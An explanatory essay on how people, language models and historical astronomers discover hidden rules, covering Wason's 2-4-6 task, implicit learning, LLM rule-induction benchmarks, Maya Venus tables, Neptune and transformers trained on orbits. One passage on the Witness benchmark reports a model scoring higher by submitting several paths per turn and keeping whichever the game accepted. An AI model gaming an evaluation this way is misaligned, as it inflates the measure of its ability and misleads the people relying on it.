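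Predicting a generator can take more ability than running it if the generator uses hidden information or computes things in an easier order. For example, if factoring is hard, multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. But a learner may not acquire the extra ability, and its predictions may stay mediocre. The difficulty of the task also doesn't determine how the learner makes its predictions. A network that learned the Mersenne Twister arrived at the generator's own formula, while networks that learned linear congruential generators found a different method.

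## People and language models facing a hidden rule

The transformers that Tao and colleagues trained on pseudorandom numbers could output only numbers, so the researchers had to look inside them to find out how they made their predictions. Experimenters can ask a person what the rule is, as psychologists have done since the 1950s, and researchers now ask language models too. A learner may answer well but state the rule badly, or the reverse.

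### The 2-4-6 task

In the best-known experiment of this kind, the British psychologist Peter Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind (*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, 1960). The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, giving a reason for each, and Wason said whether each set fitted. Once they felt highly confident, they announced what they thought the rule was. If they were wrong, he told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

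The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right on their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced a rule. The most common mistake was "numbers that go up by two".

One 19-year-old student tried 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. All of them fitted the hidden rule, and she announced that each number was two more than the last. Told this was wrong, she tried 2 6 10 and 1 50 99, which also fitted, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. She then tried 3 10 17 and 0 3 6, and announced that neighbouring numbers always differed by the same amount, which is nearly the same rule. Her fourth announcement reworded it again. She then tried 1 4 9, the first set that fitted the hidden rule but not her own, and got the answer after 17 minutes.

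Wason counted how many of each student's sets contradicted the reasons the student had written down. Students whose first rule was correct tried 1.79 contradicting sets for every set that agreed, compared with 0.24 for students whose first rule was wrong. The successful students also tried an average of eight sets before announcing a rule, while the others tried fewer than four. After Wason rejected a rule, the student's next set still fitted that rule more than half the time.

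Before her first announcement, the 19-year-old had expected every set to fit and had been right every time, even though her rule was wrong. She would also have done fairly well on sets chosen at random by somebody else. Three different numbers can come in six orders, only one of which is increasing, so someone who believes the rule is "up by two" would answer "no" to almost every random set and be right about five times in six (83%).

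### When it makes sense to test what you expect

Psychologists came to call this behaviour confirmation bias, a tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the students were using a strategy that often works. In this strategy, which they called the positive test strategy, people try cases they expect to fit the rule. A negative test tries a case they expect not to fit.

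In Wason's task, positive tests can't reveal the student's mistake. The student guesses that the numbers must go up by two, but the real rule is that they must increase. Every set that goes up by two is also increasing, so a student who tries only such sets will always hear "yes". If the real rule had been "consecutive even numbers", only a positive test could have refuted the guess. For example, 1 3 5 goes up by two but breaks that rule. If the rule had been "three even numbers", either a positive or a negative test could have refuted the guess.

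A learner doesn't know in advance which of these situations it is in, but it may know roughly how common its target is. Suppose 100 people out of 10,000 have a disease, and a hypothesis about risk factors picks out 100 people, 60 of whom have it. Examining someone the hypothesis picks out (a positive test) reveals a mistake 40% of the time. Examining someone it passes over (a negative test) reveals one only 0.4% of the time, because 40 of those 9,900 people have the disease. In general, if the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as there really are, and these make up a share p of the total, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to find a mistake as a negative one, so positive tests find mistakes more often when p is less than half.

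This argument supports positive testing in general, but the strategy didn't suit Wason's students. Increasing sets are a minority of all possible sets, as the argument requires, but "up by two" covers only a tiny part of them, so the students' hypothesis was far too narrow. Klayman and Ha accepted that people keep using positive tests in situations where those tests fail.

They also described an experiment from 1980 in which Ryan Tweney and colleagues changed only the feedback. Instead of answering "yes" or "no", they called each set that fit Wason's rule a DAX and every other set a MED. People did much better, although they made even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated MED as a second rule to discover and tried sets that they expected to be MEDs. If such a set turned out to be a DAX, they learned that their idea of a DAX was too narrow.

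### Letter strings and a sugar factory

Wason's students could usually put their rule into words, even when it was wrong. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber published experiments in which people seemed to learn rules they couldn't state. He generated strings of letters with a finite-state grammar, which is much like one of Moore's machines except that it prints a letter each time it changes state. Participants memorised some of the strings without knowing that they followed rules. Reber then told them about the rules' existence and asked them to judge whether new strings followed the same rules. Their answers were correct about 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but they couldn't describe the grammar.

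Reber called this implicit learning. He intended the task as a laboratory version of learning a language, according to *Implicit Learning*, a later history by Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues. Most people can speak their native language correctly without being able to list its rules.

In 1984, Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent reported a similar result with a generator that people had to control. Participants managed a simulated sugar factory. In each period they chose the size of the workforce, saw how much sugar the factory produced, and tried to keep production at 9,000 tons. They didn't know the formula, which was

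Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁ + r,

where Pₜ is production in thousands of tons, Wₜ is the workforce in hundreds, Pₜ₋₁ is the previous period's production, and r is −1, 0 or 1 at random.

Because of the formula, the obvious strategy of keeping the workforce at 900 can fail. If production is already 9,000 tons, 900 workers will keep it there, apart from random variation. But if the factory is making 6,000 tons when a manager sets the workforce at 900, production jumps to 12,000, falls back to 6,000 and keeps swinging between the two. If the manager first sets the workforce at 800 and then at 900, production goes to 10,000, then 8,000, then 10,000 again, which is close enough to count as success.

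With practice, participants got better at controlling the factory but no better at answering written questions about how it worked. When Berry and Broadbent explained how to reach the target, participants answered the questions better but didn't control the factory any better, unless they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them.

In 1995, Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey found that people controlled the factory better in situations they had already met than in new ones, and that a lookup table of past successes could account for this. This suggests that practice had taught them which actions worked in particular situations. Someone with such a table can say that using 800 workers succeeded at 6,000 tons, but has no general formula to report.

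### Rules or fragments?

David Shanks and Mark St. John made a broader objection in 1994. They reviewed the evidence for unconscious learning and set two conditions for demonstrating it. People must fail to answer questions about the information they used, and those questions must be sensitive enough to bring out everything they consciously know. They concluded that no experiment had clearly met both conditions.

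A toy grammar shows why the first condition matters. Suppose a grammatical string consists of one or more Ps between two Ts or between two Vs, as in TPT, TPPT and VPPPV. These strings contain only five pairs of neighbouring letters: TP, PP, PT, VP and PV. Someone who remembers only the pairs will correctly reject TVT, but will accept TPPV, whose first and last letters don't match. If half the test strings are grammatical, and three fifths of the others contain an unfamiliar pair, this person will get 80% right, about as many as Reber's participants. The person couldn't state the rules of the grammar, but could answer questions about the pairs.

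There is good evidence that people can judge strings from a hidden grammar by relying on familiar letter pairs rather than abstract rules. In *Synthetic grammar learning* (1990), Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that participants were much better at rejecting strings with a forbidden pair than strings with permitted pairs in a forbidden order. In a 1992 follow-up, *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, some participants saw only a list of letter pairs, which was not enough to work out the whole grammar. These participants' results showed the same pattern that Reber and a colleague had taken as evidence of abstract rules.

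Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that people's judgements about isolated parts of strings were enough to explain how well they classified whole strings. But they didn't mention this knowledge when asked to describe freely what they had learned. So what learners can state depends partly on how they are asked, and an open question such as "What is the rule?" is a poor test of it.

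The objection also changes what the 79% means. Reber's participants may have failed to state the grammar because they had never learned it, and had instead learned something else that gave the same answer on most test strings. They might have been able to describe what they had learned if asked about letter pairs.

### Learning with and without the mechanism

None of these experiments compared learners who knew the mechanism from the start with learners who didn't. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983; journal version 1984) made this comparison with 40 people and a small control panel. The panel had a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and several lights. Everyone learned ten procedures for making one of the lights flash, or for reporting a fault if this was impossible. Two were for normal operation and eight were for malfunctions.

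Before this training, half the participants learned how the device worked. In a story borrowed from *Star Trek*, the panel controlled a starship's weapons. Power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, the knob selected one of them, and the matching button released that accumulator's energy into a "phaser bank", which made the light flash. The other participants learned the same procedures by rote.

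| | Knew how it worked | Rote learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average training time per procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses, all tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken after a week, where one was possible | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

The clearest benefit of the explanation was that it helped people find shortcuts. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made some of the procedures inefficient. For example, if the booster was broken, its light stayed off when the power came on, but the official procedure still required turning the knob and pressing the button before reporting a fault, which took seven steps. Someone who knew that all the power passed through the booster could see that this was pointless and finish in four steps. When the procedure they were told to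 use involved the main accumulator, 72% of the participants who knew the mechanism took this shortcut after a week, compared with 32% of the rote learners.

Learning the mechanism took 19 minutes on average, though, and saved less than 13 minutes of training over the ten procedures. At that rate, it would have taken about 15 procedures to make up the time spent learning the mechanism, not counting the better results afterwards.

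Knowing the mechanism didn't prevent every mistake. In one malfunction the main accumulator's light was on but the weapon wouldn't fire, so the phaser bank itself was broken and the other accumulator couldn't help. Most people in both groups tried the other accumulator anyway. After a week, only 11% of those who knew the mechanism and 21% of the rote learners handled this fault correctly. Kieras and Bovair thought people had merged the procedures into a general habit of trying both accumulators.

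In a second experiment, participants had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. Those who knew the mechanism reasoned from it and needed almost the fewest steps possible. The others used trial and error and found procedures that were about as correct, but with much more effort. Kieras concluded in a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, that the explanation helped because people could infer the exact steps from it, and that knowing the device's overall purpose or the principles behind it wasn't important.

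The panel contained no booster and no accumulators. A laboratory computer read the switches and controlled the lights, so the mechanism that helped people so much was fictional. But the story correctly described which controls and lights depended on which others, and the participants needed only that. Einstein and Infeld's man with the closed watch could likewise benefit from picturing gears that the watch doesn't contain.

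In 1980 Arthur Reber, Saul Kassin and colleagues used a diagram to explain an artificial grammar to people before, during or after their study of example strings. The earlier people saw the diagram, the better they later judged whether new strings followed the grammar. This is probably because people who saw it at the start could practise applying it to each example, while those who saw it late had already studied the strings in some other way.

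### Can a language model state what it has learned?

A language model can learn a rule during a conversation, from examples in the text, or in training, when thousands of examples gradually change the numbers inside the network. A model that learned the rule in training is more like Reber's participants, because the examples are gone by the time it is questioned.

In 2024 Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues tested whether a language model can put into words what it learned in training. They took models that could already write code and trained them further on inputs and outputs of simple functions. Each function had a meaningless name, and the training examples never included its definition. When the researchers asked for the definition without showing any examples, the models could often write it in code. They could also sometimes work out which input would produce a given output,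 although they had not been trained to do this. In another experiment, models trained only on the results of single coin flips could report which coins were biased.

This was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated rules. Like people, some models could give the outputs but couldn't state the function. A model's explanation of how it gets its answers may also be wrong, as it was when one model explained how it adds.

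Treutlein's result doesn't show that the models understood their own workings. To write a correct definition, a model needs to know what the function does, but not how its network calculates it. Similarly, Wason's successful students could say that the numbers had to increase, but had no idea how their own brains had checked whether they did.

### Games with hidden rules

During a conversation, a model can test its ideas as Wason's students did. *Schema* (2026) follows OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through one such task from *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 text games whose rules and goals are both hidden. The hidden rule in this game determines which strings of the letters a, b, c and d are acceptable. The model first learned that "a" was acceptable and guessed that strings had to end in a. When the game rejected "ba", the model added that they also had to start with a. Then "ac" turned out to be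 acceptable, which refuted both ideas. The model switched to the rule that a string needs more a's than b's, and the next three results fit it. It wrote this rule as a short program and checked it against all 107 earlier results that it could test.

The game might count the letters, or it might cross out one a for every b and check whether any a's remain. Both mechanisms give the same output for every input, so the model's correct statement of the rule doesn't show which one the game uses.

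Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published a larger test in 2026. It is based on Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s in which one player invents a secret rule and the others try to discover it by playing cards. In the one-player version, the model has up to 30 turns. On each turn it plays a card, learns whether the card fits the rule, and states its best guess at the rule and how confident it is in that guess. Fifteen models each played 78 rounds, with 26 rules such as "only red cards" and "alternate between odd and even ranks".

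The best models nearly always found the rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found it in 97% of rounds but scored only fifth, because it had the right rule for an average of 4.6 turns before announcing it. The top two, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, announced sooner. A model lost two points for a wrong announcement and one for each turn of delay, so it should have announced its rule once it was at least two-thirds sure. But most models couldn't judge how sure to be. When they reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time.

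Some models also produced rules that were too complicated. In one round the rule was that ranks come in pairs, and the accepted cards began with the six of spades and the six of diamonds. Claude Haiku 4.5's answer correctly included the matching pairs, but it also required spades in odd positions, diamonds in even positions, and no rank more than twice. The game had already accepted a third nine, which broke the last condition. The suit conditions fitted every card accepted so far, but they would have excluded cards that the real rule allowed.

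The benchmark compares a stated rule with the real one by simulating 100 ways the game could continue. The stated rule counts as correct if both rules accept and reject the same cards in every simulation. Suppose the real rule is "the same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red. From then on the rule accepts only red cards, so "only red cards" counts as correct, even though the two rules would differ in a new game that began with a black card.

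A stated rule applies to every possible input, while a series of right answers covers only the inputs that have arrived so far. Researchers can therefore find a mistake in a stated rule before it leads to a wrong answer, as Wason did with "up by two".

### Do models test their ideas better than people?

Two studies from 2026 adapted Wason's task for language models. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the sets of three numbers but used new rules and allowed 45 tests. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of these somewhat older models. As with the students, models that tried more sets that did not fit their own guesses tended to succeed more often.

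Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had designed for people. One was the DAX and MED version, and the other was to take a property of the last set and try the opposite. For models that reason at length before answering, success rose from 42% to 56% on average. For models that answer directly, trying opposites raised average success from 19% to 25%, but the DAX and MED version lowered it to 13%.

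But better testing only partly explains success. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering instead of answering directly, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though it tried far fewer sets that contradicted its guesses. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), however, models had to work out altered rules of chess, poker, dice and blackjack from example games, and writing out their reasoning sometimes made them do worse.

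*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words, because models have probably read about the original experiment. A model might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, when the rule required only that all three be animals. It then had 20 turns to propose other sets of words and announce the rule. The best of twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat, succeeded in 75% of games, and only 27% of its tests were positive. Models without extra training in reasoning made positive tests 66% to 82% of the time, and none succeeded in more than 41% of games. In the paper's statistical model, the odds of success were about 60 times lower in a game with only positive tests than in one with none.

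Bertolazzi and colleagues drew the examples from a narrower category than the real rule, so that the models' first guesses would usually be too narrow, as in Wason's task. Their results show many models don't adapt when positive tests stop being useful. But they acknowledge, following Klayman and Ha, that negative tests aren't always better than positive ones. A model that did badly here might do well at finding the risk factors for a rare disease.

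A learner can also improve its answers without forming an explanation. In *CausalGame*, a benchmark from 2026, an AI agent designs drones in batches, studies the results and refines the design. *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?*, an account by MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that led the project, reports that agents rarely worked out why some drones survived and usually didn't win.

### Knowing the rule and using it

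The hardest recent test is *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of puzzle games in which a model draws a path across a grid. Each game has hidden rules about which paths are valid. If the model submits an invalid path, the game rejects it and highlights the squares that broke a rule. Each game has 20 levels, and the first five introduce the rules on small grids.

The study tested 18 models, including some of the strongest of mid-2026, and the best solved 24% of the levels. A game ended at the first level a model failed, so this figure is lower than it would be if models could skip levels. Anthropic's Fable-5 completed almost five levels per game on average. People who didn't know the rules had solved every level. The contrast with Eleusis is large, but Eleusis uses ordinary playing cards and rules that fit into one short sentence. In this study, the rules were new and the model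 also had to find a path that obeyed them.

To separate these two difficulties, Ning and colleagues gave two models a written description of the true rules. For comparison, they tried general advice of the same length. The scores below are for the first five levels of eight games. A score of 100 means the model solved every level in about as many moves as people needed.

| | No help | General advice | True rules |
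|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

Opus-5, a large Anthropic model, solved every level once it had the rules, so its main difficulty had been discovering them. The rules hardly helped Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model. Like the sugar factory managers who had heard the best strategy, it couldn't turn what it was told into the right actions. An experimenter who asks such a learner only for the rule will overestimate what it can do.

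A model can also give right answers without knowing the rule, provided that wrong answers carry little penalty. When the models could write and run programs, Opus-5's score on a separate set of 17 games, again without the rules, rose from 30.6 to 68.1. Some of this gain came from programs that submitted three or more paths in a single turn and kept whichever one the game accepted. Excluding the levels solved this way, the score was 55.3.

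Ning and colleagues also trained the smaller model on 22 other games. In one version of the training, they gave extra credit to attempts in which the model proposed a rule it still held at the end of a successful game. This worked no better than giving every step equal credit. They think this is because a wrong rule can last through a successful game, just as "up by two" fit everything the 19-year-old student tried before she announced it.

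## Planets predicted with and without a theory

A rule can give right answers for centuries without describing any mechanism. Maya astronomers predicted when Venus would reappear as the morning star by counting days. Their table survives in the Dresden Codex, a Maya book now in Germany. It relies on Venus going through its cycle of appearances almost exactly five times in eight years. The Maya calendar year had 365 days, so eight years made 2,920 days, or 584 days per cycle.

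The average cycle lasts 583.92 days, so the table runs late by 0.08 days per cycle, or a full day every 12.5 cycles (twenty years). In UC Santa Barbara's *An Ancient Mayan Copernicus*, the archaeologist Gerardo Aldana compares this to the error that leap years correct in our own calendar. The Maya didn't need a theory to measure it. As National Geographic (2016) explains, they used old records of where Venus had been on a given day centuries before to work out where it should be now. They could see where Venus actually was whatever they had predicted, and the difference between the two positions was the correction.

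Each run of the table had to begin on the same named day of a 260-day sacred calendar, so the astronomers couldn't just drop a day every twenty years. A full run lasted 37,960 days. According to *Maya Numeration, Computation, and Calendrical Astronomy*, that is the shortest period containing a whole number of Venus cycles (65), calendar years (104) and sacred calendars (146). By the end of a full run, the table is 5.2 days late. In a reconstruction that began with the chemical engineer John Teeple around 1930, the astronomers usually stopped after 61 cycles, or 35,624 days, and went back four days. That makes 35,620 days, exactly 137 rounds of the sacred calendar. One time in five, they stopped after 57 cycles and went back eight days, which makes 128 rounds. Four runs of the first kind and one of the second cover 301 cycles, or 481 years. Without corrections, the table would be about 24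 days late by then, and the corrections remove 4 × 4 + 8 = 24 days.

The Maya may not have followed exactly this scheme. Aldana reads the word *k'al* in the text as "enclose" where earlier scholars read "tie", which leads to a simpler calculation. Either way, the astronomers needed only records and arithmetic, and could use their method without knowing what Venus was or why it moved.

Venus and Earth both orbit the Sun, which explains the 584 days. Venus takes 224.701 days and Earth takes 365.256, so Venus gains 1/224.701 − 1/365.256 = 1/583.92 of a lap each day and overtakes Earth every 583.92 days. Five cycles fit into eight years because Venus makes 13 laps in nearly the time Earth makes 8. Knowing this doesn't improve the prediction. Nobody on Earth can watch Venus complete a lap against a fixed background, so early astronomers calculated the 224.701 days from the 583.92, which a Maya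 astronomer already had.

### Balls of rock

The American physicist Richard Feynman used the Maya to make this point. In lectures mentioned in the University of Oregon's *philosophy of mathematics*, he explained the calculation 365 × 8 / 5 = 584 as counting pebbles. In an earlier lecture, "Seeking New Laws" (1964), whose transcript the writer James Clear has published, he imagined a conversation between a Maya astronomer and his student. The student suggests that the Moon and Venus might be balls of rock that go around, and that one could calculate how they move. The astronomer asks how accurately he can predict eclipses this way. When the student admits that he hasn't developed the idea very far, the astronomer replies that the existing arithmetic is better and that he should ignore his idea.

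The astronomer is right by the only test he applies. A new mechanism often predicts worse than an old table, because people have spent centuries correcting the table. But the student's idea also has consequences that the table doesn't cover. If Venus is a ball lit by the Sun, and it passes between the Sun and Earth, it should sometimes look like a crescent. Correcting the count of 584 days would not have led anyone to look for this crescent, which Galileo saw through a telescope in 1610.

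Shortly before the dialogue, Feynman discussed a harder case, in which two theories have exactly the same consequences. He accepted that scientists can't determine which is right, but thought the two were far from equivalent for someone trying to guess the next theory. A small, natural change to one may correspond to a complicated, unnatural change to the other, so people working from different theories try different things. He said every good theoretical physicist therefore knows six or seven ways of representing the same physics.

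Copernicus had the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Later in the sixteenth century, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe kept the Earth still and had the Sun circle it, while the other planets circled the Sun. The distances and directions between the Sun, the Earth and the planets can be identical in both systems, so watching the planets can't show which system is right (watching the stars eventually did). In the Copernican system, however, the Earth is one of several bodies that all circle the Sun, and the farther ones move more slowly. Someone who pictures it this way may well wonder whether the Sun moves them, as Johannes Kepler did. That question is harder to arrive at from Tycho's system, in which the Sun itself circles the Earth.

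A false picture can suggest a good theory. Feynman recalled that James Clerk Maxwell found the laws of electricity and magnetism with the help of imaginary wheels and gears in space. Nobody believes in the wheels now, but the equations were correct. Maxwell benefited from a mechanism that didn't exist, as did the people who learned to use a control panel from a story about a starship.

### The planet that Newton's law revealed

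Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation (1687) gives a reason. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant. If a single planet goes round the Sun, the law implies one of Kepler's ellipses. It also implies something that Kepler's ellipses leave out. The planets pull on one another, so none of them follows its ellipse exactly.

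William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn but still couldn't predict its path correctly. Uranus moved slightly faster than predicted until about 1822, and slightly more slowly afterwards. By 1845 it was about two minutes of arc from its predicted place, roughly a fifteenth of the apparent width of the Moon. A table-maker could have added a correction, as the Maya did for Venus, and gone on predicting Uranus. Some astronomers wondered whether gravity followed a different law so far from the Sun.

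A third possibility was an unknown planet farther out. Outer planets move more slowly, so Uranus would catch up with it and pass it. While the unknown planet was ahead, it would pull Uranus forward, and once it was behind, it would pull Uranus back. The change from too fast to too slow came in about 1822, so the unknown planet would have been in roughly the same direction from the Sun as Uranus at that time.

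The pull needed was tiny. In modern figures, Neptune has 1/19,400 of the Sun's mass. At its closest it is about 10.9 astronomical units from Uranus (one unit is the average distance from Earth to the Sun), while Uranus is 19.2 units from the Sun. Neptune's pull on Uranus, as a fraction of the Sun's, is then at most about

(1/19,400) × (19.2/10.9)² ≈ 1/6,300.

Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each worked backwards from the errors to the planet. Le Verrier first guessed its distance, then treated its mass and orbit as unknowns and looked for the values that best explained the path of Uranus. He sent his result to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. The letter arrived on 23 September 1846, and that night Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position.

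Le Verrier correctly predicted Neptune's direction but not its orbit. He put the planet at an average of 36 astronomical units from the Sun, with a period of 217 years. Its actual average distance is 30 units, and its period is 165 years. Over a few decades, a heavier, more distant planet would affect Uranus in much the same way as a lighter, closer one, so the observations didn't distinguish well between these candidates. But the candidates were in the same part of the sky.

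The same method later failed for Mercury, whose orbit turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's law implies. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time close to the Sun. Astronomers named the proposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it didn't exist. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy by replacing Newton's law. Feynman pointed out that correcting this small error took a large change in ideas. Knowing a mechanism helps people decide where to look for a repair, but Le Verrier couldn't tell from Newton's law alone whether to add a planet, as with Uranus, or replace the law, as with Mercury.

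### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a program that matched Kepler at predicting planets had also learned Newton's mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, recorded the positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer to predict the next position from the earlier ones. In solar systems it had not been trained on, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that always predicts no movement, and a hundred steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

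The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. The data therefore contained nothing like the irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and a learner could predict every orbit perfectly with Kepler's ellipses.

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues gave it a new task with very few examples and looked at how it generalised. By the no-free-lunch argument, the examples alone can't determine how a learner generalises, so its predictions on new cases reveal its assumptions. They called the test an inductive bias probe, because a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others.

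In one of the probe's simpler cases, a walker starts at the left end of a row of five positions and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. The walks "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, showed a trained network 100 walks, each with the label of its final position, and had it label new walks. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels. If a network represents walks in terms of positions, it should give those two walks the same label under every set of labels. It should also be able to give different labels to walks that end at different positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48 on the first requirement and 0.68 on the second, although its top prediction for the next move had been legal every time. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored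 0.78 and 0.92.

For the planets, the steps were as follows.

1. The researchers listed what determines the next position in Newton's mechanics, namely the bodies' relative positions, relative velocities and masses. Together these make up the state.
2. They invented 100 quantities, each a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state, and calculated the value of each at 100 points on simulated orbits.
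3. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each quantity, meaning that they trained it a little further on those 100 values.
4. Each copy then predicted its quantity for the same set of new orbits.
5. For many pairs of orbits, they measured how similar the two predictions were across all 100 copies.
6. They repeated this with an "oracle", a simple model that received the state directly, and compared the results.

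The probe measures whether the network and the oracle treat the same orbits as alike. It doesn't measure accuracy, because 100 values usually leave several reasonable ways to continue. The network mostly didn't match the oracle. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network directly on force. They fine-tuned it on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. After fine-tuning it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions in each of five random samples, which they called galaxies. In the table, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's.

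| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force | Depends on distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² | yes |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) | yes |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | no |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | no |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | yes |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp m₂)) | no |

Given predictions from an oracle with access to the state, the formula search returned Newton's law in all five samples. The safer conclusion about the network is that its predictions followed no simple law. It probably doesn't contain five strange laws of gravity. A program that searches for formulas will return one even if the predictions follow no formula, and it may then return a different one for each sample.

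A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so a network that sees only positions can't work out the mass or, therefore, the force. This could give the oracle an unfair advantage, and Vafa and colleagues allowed for it in two ways. They included two force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which left only the effect of distance to infer. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, so that both moved visibly. That network's formula was m₁/eʳ, which does weaken with distance but is still not Newton's.

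Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call this the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They conclude that researchers can't count on extracting an explanation from a network after training, and should instead design the training so that the network learns reusable mechanisms. Other work from 2026 supports their advice about training better than their doubts about extracting explanations afterwards.

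### Did the test erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argued that fine-tuning had damaged the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. Across 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's estimates of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from the network's processing of those positions.

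They traced the damage to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Fine-tuning changed the network's later layers most and made a planet's speed and its distance from the star harder to read off. Without the distance, the network couldn't express an inverse-square law. In a simulation of exploding stars, fine-tuning instead made the network look better than it was. The original network predicted the explosions badly and the linear probe found almost nothing, but the fine-tuned network estimated energy quite well because it had learned to do so during the test.

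This is good evidence that the failure on forces was partly an effect of the method, but weaker evidence that the network had learned Newton's law. The probe's estimates were off by 24.5% on average, a large error for a network that places planets so precisely, and the formula that fitted them contained 1/r² plus a leftover term. A probe can also find information that the network never uses, which is why Vafa and colleagues had tested behaviour.

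### Changing the network and its training

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the network's design. Vafa's transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. It initially had no information that symbol 3,500 is next to symbol 3,501, so it had to learn the geometry of space from examples, and it did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues examined its internal representation of the symbols, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds.

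They therefore gave their own networks ordinary numbers. With these, each small error affected the next prediction, and the predicted planet soon fell into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the networks to recover from such errors, and they then predicted better than networks that used symbols. A network given the last 100 positions still didn't work mainly with forces. Its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, as if it fitted a curve to the past positions and continued it.

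The decisive change was to let the network see only two positions. In Newton's mechanics, if the time step Δt is short, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes at the current position. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. In the units Liu and colleagues used, a planet at distance r accelerates by 1/r², and the time step is 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circle of radius 1 is now at (1, 0) and was last at (0.9801, −0.1987). A straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity subtracts 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

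Two positions don't determine an ellipse without the law of gravity, so curve-fitting is not much help to a network that sees only two. A linear probe of such a network accounted for 99.9% of the variation in force, compared with about 90% for the network that saw 100 positions. For the dimensions of the ellipse, the probe accounted for about 90% of the variation in the two-position network and 99.8% in the 100-position network.

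However, the two-position network had an easier problem than Vafa's. Every sun in Liu's simulation had the same mass, so the network could learn the strength of gravity once and use it everywhere. If the mass varied, a network would need at least a third position to infer the strength of the sun's pull. When the researchers limited the network to two positions, they also already knew that Newton's law needs only two, so the limit in effect built some knowledge of the candidate family into the network.

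The network that encoded forces also predicted less accurately over long periods than the one that fitted ellipses. Liu and colleagues think this is because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a path calculated from the last two. Feynman's Maya astronomer would have kept the ellipse network because it predicted better. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force network would predict better in situations unlike its training, an advantage Newton's theory also had.

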